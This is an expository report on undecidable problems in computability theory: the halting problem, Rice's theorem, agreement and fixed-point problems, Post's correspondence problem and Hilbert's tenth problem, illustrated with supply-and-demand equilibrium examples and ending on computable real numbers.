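# Undecidable equilibrium problems and the limits of algorithmic reasoning about systems

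## Algorithms, the halting problem and Rice's theorem

An equilibrium is a state in which a system's own rules produce no change. In economics, the standard example is a price at which buyers want exactly as much of a good as sellers offer. In game theory, it is a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, and in physics it may be a state that the laws of motion leave unchanged. An equilibrium problem is to determine whether a system has such a state and, if so, where it lies. Many of these problems are undecidable, which means that no single step-by-step procedure gives the right answer for every system of the kind in question. Such results come from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what these procedures can work out.

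Suppose a good trades only at whole-number prices p = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A demand function D gives the number of units buyers want at each price, and a supply function S gives the number sellers offer. An equilibrium is a price p with S(p) = D(p). Let D(p) be 120 − 4p up to a price of 30 and zero above that, and let S(p) be 2p. The market is in equilibrium at a price of 20, where both functions equal 40. Now suppose sellers offer one more unit at every price, so that S(p) = 2p + 1. At a price of 19, buyers want 44 units and sellers offer 39. At 20, buyers want 40 and sellers offer 41. The two lines cross between these prices, so this market has no equilibrium.

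A little algebra settles both cases because the formulas are simple. Without such formulas, one can still search by computing S and D at prices 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first price where they agree. If an equilibrium exists, the search finds it. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and the searcher never learns that there is none. Whether another procedure could always determine if an equilibrium exists, for all supply and demand functions that a program can compute, is an instance of the agreement problem. To answer it, one needs an exact definition of a program and at least one question that is known to be unanswerable by any program.

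### Programs as data

Turing (1936) gave a precise definition of a procedure in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He modelled his machine on a person with limited memory who computes with a pencil on squared paper. The machine, now known as a Turing machine, has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. At every step it reads one square. A fixed table determines, from the current state and the symbol on the square, what the machine writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next.

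The table is finite, so one can write it as a string of letters and turn the letters into digits. Turing did this for a four-state machine that prints 010101 and so on forever. Its first rule (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2) becomes the digits 3133253117, and the whole machine becomes a 47-digit number.

A program is therefore data, so one program can take another as its input. Turing used this fact to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine and carries out that machine's steps. The software that runs Python code on a laptop does the same job. As the textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) explains, the universal machine can run machines with more states than it has, as well as a copy of itself.

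The theory is the same whether "program" means a Turing machine or code in an ordinary programming language, as long as memory and time are unlimited. A program computes a function, which pairs inputs with outputs. The function is total if the program produces an output for every input, as a program that adds 1 to its input does. The function is partial if the program may run forever on some inputs. For example, a program might take a number x and try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is x. It outputs 3 on input 9 but runs forever on input 10, so the function has no value at 10.

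A common version of the Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, which roughly means anything a person could work out by following fixed rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "effective" is an informal notion, and Turing wrote that all arguments for it are fundamentally "appeals to intuition".

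### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about a collection of cases, usually an infinite one. O'Connor (2023), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, defines it as a set of cases together with the subset for which the answer is yes. The problem is decidable if some total computable function has the value 1 on that subset and 0 everywhere else. For example, "Is n a prime number?" is decidable. For any n above 1, an algorithm can divide n by every number from 2 to n − 1, and n is prime if every division leaves a remainder. This is slow when n is large, but it always finishes, and decidability doesn't depend on speed.

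A question is semi-decidable if a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". An example is whether a given program halts (finishes) on a given input. Running the program will eventually confirm that it halts if it does, but otherwise the run will never end.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a procedure that determines in finite time, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input.

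A working halting tester would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Universality and uncomputability* gives a short Python program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not such a sum. The program halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

Suppose, then, that someone has written a halting tester T. Given any program p and any input x, T always finishes. It outputs "halts" if p halts on x and "runs forever" if p does not. The usual proof that T cannot exist, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, lay out in a few lines, uses T as a component of a new program C, for "contrary". The input to C is the text of a program p, and C works as follows:

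1. Run T on the program p, with p's own text as the input.
2. If T outputs "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If T outputs "runs forever", stop at once.

If T is a program, C is too, and we can run C on its own text. C first runs T on the program C with input C, and T has two possible outputs.

If T outputs "halts", C enters the endless loop in step 2 and never halts, so T's output is wrong.

Suppose instead that the output is "runs forever". Then C goes to step 3 and stops. T is wrong in this case too.

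T always finishes, by assumption, and has no other possible output, so it is wrong about at least one program. The same argument applies to any T, so no program decides the halting problem.

For any tester, the proof supplies a program on which that tester fails. *Universality and uncomputability* gives the example of a crude tester that outputs "runs forever" whenever a program's text contains the word "while" or "for". The contrary program for this tester has a "while" in its endless loop, so the tester outputs "runs forever" and the contrary program stops. One could improve the tester so that it gets this program right, but the improved tester has a contrary program of its own.

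The proof depends on the assumption that T always finishes. If T could run forever without any output, C might never finish its first step, and T would have made no mistake. So the proof does not rule out a tester that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. It also does not rule out showing that one particular program halts, because it is about a single method for all programs.

It also follows that non-halting is not semi-decidable. If one program could confirm every case of halting and another every case of non-halting, we could decide the halting problem by running the two in alternating steps until one of them stopped with the answer. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program in a strictly repeating loop is easy to detect, because the same state, position and tape contents eventually recur together, and from then on everything must repeat. But no general method can recognise every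 program that runs forever without repeating itself, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for one that does not exist. The search for an equilibrium price in a market that has none is a computation of this sort.

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will print digits forever. He knew of a short proof by contradiction but worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave a different one. It assumes that such a test exists and uses it to build a machine that works through the list of all machines, copying one digit from each machine that passes.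 When this machine reaches its own number, it gets stuck, because it must compute its own next digit before it can print that digit.

Turing then showed that no machine can determine whether a given machine ever prints the symbol 0. He used this to prove that no general method can determine whether a logical formula is provable, which settled the *Entscheidungsproblem* of his title. Hamkins and Nenu think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting theorem, mainly because this printing problem is so close to the halting problem.

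### Reductions

An algorithm for the printing problem would also solve the halting problem. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that does exactly what p does on x, except that just before halting it prints a special symbol that p never uses. The new program prints the symbol if and only if p halts on x, so checking whether it ever prints the symbol would tell us whether p halts. Since no algorithm can decide this for every p and x, the printing problem is undecidable.

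A reduction from problem A to problem B is a program R that turns each case a of A into a case R(a) of B with the same answer. If B were decidable, we could decide A by computing R(a) and applying the method for B. Hence if A is undecidable, so is B.

To prove that a new problem is undecidable, one translates the halting problem into the new problem. Beginners often translate in the other direction, which shows only that the new problem is no harder than halting, and that is true of many easy problems. The translation itself must also always finish. In the printing example it does, even when p runs forever, because the translation only writes the text of the new program and never runs it.

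### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide whether every program halts, and the same is true of practically every other question about what programs do. Rice proved this in a 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University and published the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953).

Rice's theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its text is written. *Universality and uncomputability* compares two short programs. One takes a number k and returns 2 × k. The other starts from 0 and adds 2 as many times as its input specifies. Both compute the same function on whole numbers, so any semantic property of one is also a property of the other. For example, the output of both is never smaller than the input. Containing the variable k is not a semantic property, because it is true of only one program's text.

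*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) defines a property P as semantic if any two programs that compute the same partial function either both have P or both lack it. Two programs compute the same partial function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same outputs on those inputs. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

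Take the property "outputs 0 on every input". It is semantic, and clearly some programs have it while others do not. Suppose that a checker Z decided it. Given any program p and input x, one could write the text of the following program q:

- On input y, first run p on x and discard the result. Then output 0.

If p halts on x, then q finishes its first stage and outputs 0 on every input y. If p runs forever on x, then q never finishes its first stage and outputs nothing on any input. We could therefore decide whether p halts on x, for any p and x, by applying Z to q. This would make the halting problem decidable, which it is not, so Z cannot exist.

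Very little in this argument depends on the number 0. For the general proof, let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and let E be a program that loops forever on every input. Suppose that E lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program k has it. Given p and x, write a program q as before, with k in place of the final instruction:

- On input y, first run p on x and discard the result. Then run k on y and output whatever k outputs.

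If p halts on x, q computes the same partial function as k. Since k has P and P is semantic, q has P. If p runs forever on x, q runs forever on every input, as E does. Since E lacks P, so does q. A method for deciding P would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

In the remaining case, E has P. We choose as k a program that lacks P and build q in the same way. Then q lacks P exactly when p halts on x, so a method for deciding P again decides halting, with "yes" and "no" swapped.

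Before stating Rice's theorem in general, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves a single case directly: no program can decide, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds 1 to a number. So if a teacher sets "write a program that adds 1" as an exercise, no marking program can accept every correct answer and reject all others. Comparing answers with a finite list of correct programs would not work, because infinitely many programs compute this function, some in very roundabout ways.

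Rice stated the theorem for sets of whole numbers that a program can list. He concluded that there is no effective general method for getting any information about the set from the program, though he added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." This conclusion is stronger than the theorem if "information" includes answers that arrive only when they are "yes". For example, whether a program's list contains the number 5 is semi-decidable, since one can run the program and wait for 5 to appear. Rice proves a theorem to this effect in the same paper.

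Harvey Mudd College's *Computability and Uncomputability* notes that Rice's theorem does not determine which properties are semi-decidable. "Outputs 0 on input 5" is semi-decidable because a single run can confirm it, but "outputs 0 on every input" is not. Turing's question of whether a machine prints digits forever has a similar "for every" form. Hamkins and Nenu show that it is strictly harder than the halting problem, meaning that even a device that could answer every halting question could not decide it.

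### What falls outside Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, many of which are easy to check. Reading a program is enough to find out whether it contains the variable k or has a comment before every function. But some properties that are not semantic are still undecidable. *Universality and uncomputability* gives the example of halting on input 0 and containing no variable named "Yale". This property is not semantic, because one program can have it while another that computes the same function lacks it. It is undecidable because anyone who could decide it could take an arbitrary program, rename the variable if it occurs, and find out whether the program halts on 0.

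Rice's theorem also does not cover running time on a given input. A fast program and a slow program may compute the same function, so "halts on x within a million steps" is not a semantic property. It is also decidable, because one can run the program for a million steps and see whether it halts. Whether a machine halts on x without leaving a fixed stretch of tape is decidable too. Within that stretch, only finitely many combinations of state, position and tape contents are possible. If the machine runs long enough, it must halt, leave the stretch or repeat a combination, and if it repeats one, it will loop forever.

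Rice's theorem also does not apply to finite tables. If a finite table lists all of a function's values, one can check any claim about particular entries by going through the rows. In a market where the law caps the price at 1,000, S and D are two tables with 1,001 rows each, and comparing them row by row either finds an equilibrium or shows that there is none. This works only if the table already exists. Rice's theorem still applies to "halts on input 0", even though that property concerns a single input, because the attempt to fill in that one entry may never end.

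Some questions about programs become decidable when the programs are guaranteed to halt, but others remain undecidable. If a program computes a total function, one can decide whether it outputs 0 on input 5 by running it on 5. Rice proved that the guarantee does not help with questions about the sets that total functions list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from the programs which sets have it. The supply and demand functions of the whole-number market come with the same guarantee, because each has a value at every price. Without a cap, though, an equilibrium could lie at any of infinitely many prices.

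## Finding an input where two computable functions agree

The market with whole-number prices and no price cap is a case of the agreement problem. This problem asks whether f(x) = g(x) for some x, given programs for two functions f and g that are defined on every natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Anyone can check a single x by running both programs, but no algorithm can answer the question for every such pair of programs.

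### The undecidability proof

Take any program M, together with the input it is to run on, and define two functions:

- f(x) = 1 if M halts within x steps, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.
- g(x) = 1 for every x.

To compute f(x), one runs M for at most x steps and checks whether it has halted. This always takes finite time, so f is total even if M never halts. The two functions agree at x exactly when M halts within x steps, so they agree at some x if and only if M halts.

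An algorithm can write the program for f by adding a step counter to the text of M. This reduces the halting problem to the agreement problem, so the agreement problem is undecidable.

Suppose that M halts at step 7. The values are then as follows:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

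The functions first agree at 7, and they agree at every later input. If M never halts, the middle row is all zeros. A search up to x = 1,000,000 would find only zeros in that case, and also if M halted at step 1,000,001.

Let f be the supply in a market and g the demand. Buyers want one unit at any price. Sellers offer one unit if the price is at least the number of steps M takes to halt, and nothing otherwise. As in a textbook market, supply never falls and demand never increases as the price rises, yet no algorithm can decide for every M whether such a market has an equilibrium. This remains true even if the demand function is known in advance, since g is the same for every M.

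### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function h is an input x with h(x) = x, so it is an agreement between h and the function that leaves every number unchanged. Special cases of an undecidable problem are sometimes decidable, which means that fixed points need a proof of their own. Given M, let

- h(x) = x if M halts within x steps, and h(x) = x + 1 otherwise.

If M halts at step 7, then h(0) = 1, h(1) = 2 and so on up to h(6) = 7. From 7 onwards, h(n) = n, so every such number is a fixed point. If M never halts, h adds 1 to every number and has no fixed point. An algorithm that could determine whether a total computable function has a fixed point would again decide the halting problem.

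Any agreement problem also translates into a fixed-point problem. Given f and g, let h(x) = x if f(x) = g(x), and h(x) = x + 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x). The fixed points of h are exactly the inputs at which f and g agree, so the results below about agreement also hold for fixed points on the natural numbers.

### Which answers a search can confirm

Whether two computable functions agree on some input is semi-decidable, because a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on will find such an input if one exists. No program can confirm every case in which there is no such input, because the functions f and g built from M disagree on every input if and only if M never halts, and non-halting is not semi-decidable.

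If f and g are guaranteed to agree somewhere, the search will eventually find an agreement, so the problem is solvable. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes, though, and no algorithm can compute a limit for every pair of programs. Suppose a program B, given any programs for f and g, always returned a number b such that if the functions agree at all, they agree at some x no larger than b. We could then check every x up to b and, if none worked, conclude that f and g never agree. This would decide the agreement problem, which is undecidable, so B cannot exist.

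A limit does exist for pairs of programs with a combined length of n characters, because there are only finitely many such pairs. Among the pairs whose functions are total and agree somewhere, let L(n) denote the latest position of a first agreement. But no computable function is at least as large as L(n) for every n, since such a function could serve as B.

For small machines, people have worked out limits of this kind by hand and by computer. The fifth busy beaver number, 47,176,870, is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (2025) describes how the busy beaver challenge, a collaborative project, established this value with a proof in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Computing f(47,176,870) is now enough to determine whether a given machine M of this kind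 halts. The theorem about B implies that no single algorithm will produce the corresponding number for every size of machine.

### Agreement on every input

A programmer who rewrites a function to make it faster usually wants the new version to agree with the old one on every input. Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023) gives the example of a reviewer who has to check such a rewrite in an unfamiliar codebase.

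If f and g are total and don't agree on every input, a search through the inputs will eventually find an x at which they differ. But no program can confirm agreement in every case where f and g do agree on all inputs. Let f be the function built from M above, and let g be the function that is always 0. These two agree on every input exactly when M never halts, so a program that confirmed every case of complete agreement would also confirm every case of non-halting, which no program can do.

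The proof in Computer Things covers programs that may run forever and uses the construction from the proof of Rice's theorem. A program q first runs an arbitrary program p and then does whatever a fixed, always-halting program k does, so q and k are equivalent exactly when p halts. Without the guarantee that both functions are total, a method for refuting equivalence would confirm that p never halts, so neither "yes" nor "no" is semi-decidable.

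Programmers can still make safe changes. Adding an instruction that has no effect always gives an equivalent program, and many compilers apply changes that people have proved harmless. The undecidable problem is to determine whether two programs are equivalent without a record of how one came from the other.

### Agreement on infinitely many inputs

Two functions may agree at some inputs without agreeing at all of them. For example, let f(x) be 1 if x and x + 2 are both prime and 0 otherwise, and let g(x) be 1 for every x. These functions agree at 3, 5, 11 and 17, and the twin prime conjecture is that they agree at infinitely many inputs.

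No finite search can settle whether two functions agree infinitely often. After a thousand agreements, or a long stretch without any, there may or may not be another. Two functions built from M prove that neither answer can always be confirmed. The function that becomes 1 once M halts agrees with g infinitely often exactly when M halts. The function that starts at 1 and becomes 0 once M halts agrees with g infinitely often exactly when M doesn't halt. No program can confirm every case of non-halting, but one that confirmed every "no" would do so through the first function, and one that confirmed every "yes" would do so through the second.

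Logicians sort such questions into the arithmetical hierarchy. They write each question as a condition that a program can check, preceded by phrases of the form "there is a number" and "for every number", and count how often the two kinds of phrase alternate:

- "There is an x with f(x) = g(x)" has one phrase and belongs to the class Σ₁, which contains exactly the semi-decidable questions.
- "For every x, f(x) = g(x)" belongs to Π₁, the class of questions for which a program can confirm every "no".
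- "For every n there is an x larger than n with f(x) = g(x)" belongs to Π₂. This is agreement on infinitely many inputs.

The hierarchy has infinitely many levels, and each contains questions that do not occur at any lower level. A device that could answer every halting question would settle the first two versions of the agreement problem, because it could determine whether the search for an agreement, or for a difference, ever stops, but it would not settle the third. For a machine that prints digits, let f(x) be 1 if the machine prints a digit at step x and 0 otherwise. Then f agrees with the constant function 1 infinitely often exactly when the machine prints infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu showed that deciding whether a machine does this, a question from Turing's 1936 paper, is strictly harder than the halting problem.

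### Post's correspondence problem

The functions in the proofs so far simulate an arbitrary program step by step, but the problem can be undecidable even when f and g come from a simple class. In 1946 the logician Emil Post described an undecidable problem in which both functions only replace letters with strings.

The problem is usually drawn as a puzzle with tiles. Each tile has one string on top and another below, and there are unlimited copies of each tile. The player has to lay one or more tiles in a row so that the top strings, read from left to right, spell the same thing as the bottom strings. Consider three tiles:

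| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | baa |
| 2 | ab | aa |
| 3 | bba | bb |

Only tile 3 can come first, because the two strings on tile 1 differ in their first letter and the two on tile 2 differ in their second. After tile 3, the top row is bba and the bottom row is bb, so the top is ahead by an a. The next tile's bottom string must therefore start with a, and only tile 2's does. Adding tile 2 makes the rows bbaab and bbaa, so the top is now ahead by a b.

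Tiles 1 and 3 both fit here. Tile 1 leads to a dead end, because the only tile that fits after it is another tile 1, and nothing fits after that. With tile 3, the rows are bbaabbba and bbaabb. The top is ahead by ba, and tile 1 completes both rows. The solution is 3, 2, 3, 1, and both rows spell bbaabbbaa.

Stated as an agreement problem, f replaces 1, 2 and 3 by a, ab and bba, while g replaces them by baa, aa and bb. The question is whether f(w) = g(w) for some non-empty word w in the symbols 1, 2 and 3. Since all such words can be numbered, f and g are in effect very simple computable functions on the natural numbers.

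If we remove tile 1 from the set, there is no solution, because the top row always ends in ab or ba and the bottom row always ends in aa or bb. A different set of tiles would need a different argument.

The proof that no algorithm solves every puzzle turns a Turing machine into a set of tiles. A string can record everything about the machine at one moment by listing the symbols on the tape, with the name of the current state just before the symbol the machine is reading. For example, 11q₄01 means that the tape holds 1101 and the machine is in state q₄, reading the 0. If the machine's rule for this situation is to write 1, move right and go to state q₇, the next string is 111q₇1.

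The starting tile puts the machine's first string on the bottom row, so the bottom is one string ahead. To catch up, the top row has to spell that string, but the tiles are designed so that spelling a string on top produces the machine's next string below. Most are copying tiles, with the same symbol on top and below, and a separator # marks the end of each string. Each rule of the machine also has its own tile. The tile for the example rule has q₄0 on top and 1q₇ below, so laying tiles that spell 1, 1, q₄0, 1, # on top produces 1, 1, 1q₇, 1, # underneath. The bottom is then one string ahead again.

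If the machine runs forever, the top row never catches up. If it halts, extra tiles let the player delete symbols next to the halting state, one per pass, until the two rows are equal. A match therefore exists exactly when the machine halts. A copying tile by itself is already a match, so the full proof uses two versions of each symbol to force the player to begin with the starting tile.

Ehrenfeucht, Karhumäki and Rozenberg showed in 1982 that the problem is decidable for two different tiles, and Neary showed in 2015 that it is undecidable for five. It is also decidable for any number of tiles if the strings contain only the letter a, because then only their lengths matter. A match exists if some tile has strings of equal length, or if one tile has a longer string on top and another has a longer string on the bottom. For example, if the top string is 3 letters longer on the first tile and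 the bottom string is 2 letters longer on the second, two copies of the first and three of the second give the top and bottom the same total length.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

Polynomials are functions built from numbers and variables using only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians studied when two polynomials agree long before there was a theory of algorithms. A Diophantine equation, such as x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must be integers. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a process that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution.

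Moving the negative terms to the other side gives x² = 2y² + 1, where both sides are polynomials with natural coefficients. They agree at x = 3 and y = 2, where both are 9. The polynomials x² and 4y + 2 never agree, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, not 2. Decidability is the same whether the variables stand for integers or natural numbers. We can replace a natural unknown with a² + b² + c² + d², since every natural number is a sum of four squares, and an integer unknown with the difference of two natural unknowns.

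No algorithm can decide in general whether two polynomials agree at some natural inputs. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved this by showing how to turn any program M into two polynomials that agree at some natural inputs exactly when M halts. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) gives the history. By 1960 Davis, Putnam and Robinson had a proof for equations that may also contain unknowns as exponents, as in 2ⁿ. To remove these exponents, they needed a polynomial equation in n, m and some further unknowns that has a solution exactly when m = 2ⁿ. Many mathematicians doubted that one existed.

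Matiyasevich closed the gap in 1970 using the Fibonacci numbers, which also grow exponentially. Later proofs use equations like x² − 3y² = 1. The values of y in this equation's natural-number solutions, written y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on, are 0, 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, .... After the first two, each value is four times the previous one minus the one before that. The sequence grows exponentially, although the equation that defines it contains only squares.

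We still need to extract the position n from the value yₙ, because n plays the part of the exponent. The solution uses divisibility. Sun (2026), in *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns*, gives the general fact that the square of yᵣ divides yₙ exactly when r × yᵣ divides n. For r = 2 we have y₂ = 4, so 16 should divide yₙ exactly when n is a multiple of 8. The first positive multiple of 16 in the list is indeed y₈ = 10864, which is 16 × 679. We can write "16 divides yₙ" as the polynomial equation 16t = yₙ, with a new unknown t, and so express a fact about the position n using only the value yₙ.

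A computer can check an argument this long. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* notes that Rocq's library of undecidable problems includes the full negative answer to Hilbert's problem.

### How many unknowns it takes

The undecidability holds even for equations with a limited number of unknowns. Matiyasevich announced in 1975 that 9 natural-number unknowns are enough, and Sun proved in 1992 that 11 integer unknowns are. Sun's new paper lowers these numbers to 8 and 9, respectively.

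The polynomials with few unknowns are enormous. For 8 natural-number unknowns, Sun's bound on the degree (the highest total power in any term) is about 3.6 × 10³⁷. With 47 unknowns, degree 4 is enough. In the 1920s, Thoralf Skolem had already found a way to reduce any equation to degree 4 by adding unknowns. For example, setting u = x² turns x³ = y + 1 into ux = y + 1. This equation and u = x² both hold exactly when (u − x²)² + (ux − y − 1)² = 0, which has degree 4.

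A guarantee that there is at most one solution doesn't help either. For arbitrary programs this is easy to show, by letting f(x) be 1 only if M halts at exactly step x. For polynomials it is much harder, and the proof came in 2026 from an unreleased OpenAI model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the model's manuscripts, includes this proof and another showing that Hilbert's problem is also undecidable for rational numbers. The problem had already been settled for integers and many related number systems. Koymans and Pagano describe their proof that it is undecidable in every infinite system generated from finitely many elements by addition, subtraction and multiplication.

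### Functions for which agreement is decidable

If f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = cx + d, the functions agree where (a − c)x = d − b. When a and c differ, one division shows whether x is a natural number, and when they are equal, the functions agree everywhere or nowhere. The two markets at the start of the report are examples, since they reduce to 6p = 120 and 6p = 119. Linear equations with more variables are still decidable. For example, ax + by = c has a solution in integers x and y exactly when the greatest common divisor of a and b divides c, provided a and b are not both 0.

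Whether two polynomials in one variable agree at some whole number is decidable, for a reason Sun gives in a single line. Take x³ and 7x + 6. If they agree at some x of at least 1, then x³ = 7x + 6, which is at most 7x² + 6x² = 13x². Dividing by x² gives x ≤ 13, so we only need to check the numbers from 0 to 13, and the two polynomials agree at 3, where both are 27. With 7x + 5 in place of 7x + 6, the limit is 12, and none of the numbers up to 12 works. In general, after moving everything to one side, no solution can be larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients except the leading one. B would have had to compute this kind of search limit for arbitrary programs. It exists for polynomials in one variable because the highest power eventually outgrows the other terms.

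This argument fails in several variables because large terms can cancel each other. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* notes that there is still an algorithm for all equations of degree two, in any number of unknowns. For equations of any degree in two unknowns, mathematicians have an algorithm only for a special case, although Koymans and Pagano write that most of them expect a general one to exist.

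### Kleene's recursion theorem

Another theorem about fixed points seems to give the opposite result. Stephen Kleene proved it in 1938, and its simplest form is due to Hartley Rogers. Let t be any total computable function that maps program texts to program texts. Then there is a program e that computes the same partial function as t(e), and an algorithm can produce e from the text of a program for t. So every such t leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

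The construction takes two steps:

1. For any program p, let D(p) be the following program: "On input y, run p on its own text. If this outputs the text of a program, run that program on y." Writing D(p) always finishes, even if running it would not.
2. Let m be the program that turns any p into t(D(p)), and let e be D(m).

On input y, e follows the instructions for D(m). It first runs m on the text of m, and the output is t(D(m)), which is t(e). It then runs t(e) on y. So e does the same thing as t(e) on every input.

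For example, let t(p) be a program that prints the text of p. Then t(e) prints the text of e, and since e behaves in the same way, e prints its own text. Now let t(p) be a program that runs p and adds 1 to its output. In this case e runs forever on every input, because any number it output would have to equal itself plus 1. Since t(e) starts by running e, it also runs forever.

It is undecidable whether a total function on the natural numbers has a fixed point, meaning a number that the function maps to itself. Kleene's theorem uses a weaker sense of the term, in which a program e is a fixed point of a transformation t if e and t(e) compute the same function, even if their texts differ. Every program transformation has a fixed point in this sense, and we can compute one. Suppose, for example, that all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on in some standard way, and that t turns program x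 into program x + 1. As a function on numbers, t has no fixed point, but by Kleene's theorem there are two neighbouring programs in the list that compute the same function. Similarly, the function h from the fixed-point proof, read as a transformation of programs, always has a fixed point in Kleene's sense, whether or not M halts.

Every transformation has a fixed point of this kind, so there is no need for an algorithm to decide whether one exists. But deciding whether a given program is a fixed point can be undecidable. For example, let t replace every program with one particular program k. Then a program p is a fixed point exactly when it computes the same function as k, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide that for every p.

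Kleene's theorem gives a second proof that the agreement problem is undecidable. Suppose a program A always halts and is meant to solve the problem. For any program p, let f(x) be 1 if p halts on input 0 within x steps and 0 otherwise, and let t(p) be this program: "Run A on f and the constant function 1. If the output is 'they agree somewhere', run forever. If it is 'they never agree', halt."

Let f be the function for p = e, where e is the program that behaves like t(e). If A outputs "they agree somewhere", e runs forever, so f is always 0 and the functions never agree. If A outputs "they never agree", e halts, and f is 1 from that step on. A is wrong either way. An algorithm can produce e from t, so anyone who has the text of A can write down a pair of functions on which A fails.

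## Fixed points and market prices over the real numbers

The market with supply 2p + 1 and demand 120 − 4p has no equilibrium at a whole-number price, but its two lines cross at p = 119/6, or about 19.83. If prices can be any real number, continuous supply and demand curves always meet, provided demand is larger at low prices and supply is larger at high ones. We then know that an equilibrium exists, but an algorithm still has to find it. Since a real number can have infinitely many digits, we first need to define what it means to find one.

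### Computable real numbers

A real number is computable if some program, given any n, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it. For example, π is computable because a program can approximate it to any requested accuracy in finite time, even though no program can finish printing its digits. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (Potgieter, 2008) uses this definition and calls a point of the plane computable if both its coordinates are.

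There are far more real numbers than programs, so most real numbers are not computable. To define one, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let s be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every i for which program i halts on input 0. We can approach s from below by running more programs for longer, adding 2⁻ⁱ whenever program i halts. If s were computable, we could wait until the running total was less than 2⁻ⁿ below s. Any of the first n programs that had not halted by then would never halt, since its halting would add at least 2⁻ⁿ. This would solve the halting problem. Brattka (2016), in *Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach*, traces the observation to Turing and the first rigorous proof to Ernst Specker in 1949.

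No algorithm can decide whether two computable real numbers are equal. Given any program M, let a be 2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step k, and 0 if M never halts. The number a is computable, because we can approximate it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running M for n steps and outputting 2⁻ᵏ if M halts at step k, and 0 otherwise. But a = 0 exactly when M never halts, so an algorithm that decided whether a = 0 would solve the halting problem. Inequality, unlike equality, is semi-decidable, because close enough approximations of two different numbers show that they differ.

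*Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) describes consumers who compare bundles of goods using a program. The program can confirm that a consumer strictly prefers one bundle to another, but indifference is generally not computable.

A function f of real numbers is computable if an algorithm can approximate f(x) to any requested accuracy from good enough approximations of x. Émile Borel saw in 1912, before anyone had formally defined algorithms, that all such functions are continuous. The algorithm uses only finitely many approximations of x before producing an output, and those approximations fit every number close enough to x. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point is therefore not computable.

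### Finding where a curve crosses zero

By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other is zero somewhere between. Supply minus demand is such a function, and its zeros are the equilibrium prices. If the function is computable, it always has a computable zero. There are two cases:

- If f is zero at some fraction, that fraction is a computable zero.
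- If f is not zero at any fraction, we can repeatedly cut the interval in half. The midpoint is a fraction, so f is not zero there, and an accurate enough calculation gives its sign. We keep the half whose ends have opposite signs, and the intervals close in on a zero.

Either way, a program for a zero exists. But the proof does not determine which case applies, and Brattka notes that no single algorithm can produce a zero from a program for f.

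A function with a nearly flat stretch shows why. For a small number a, define f on the interval from 0 to 3 as follows:

- f(x) = x − 1 + a for x from 0 to 1
- f(x) = a for x from 1 to 2
- f(x) = x − 2 + a for x from 2 to 3

| a | Where f(x) = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | only at x = 0.999 |
| 0 | at every x from 1 to 2 |
| −0.001 | only at x = 2.001 |

If f is supply minus demand, the two are almost equal at every price between 1 and 2. A tiny fall in supply moves the equilibrium price from just under 1 to just over 2.

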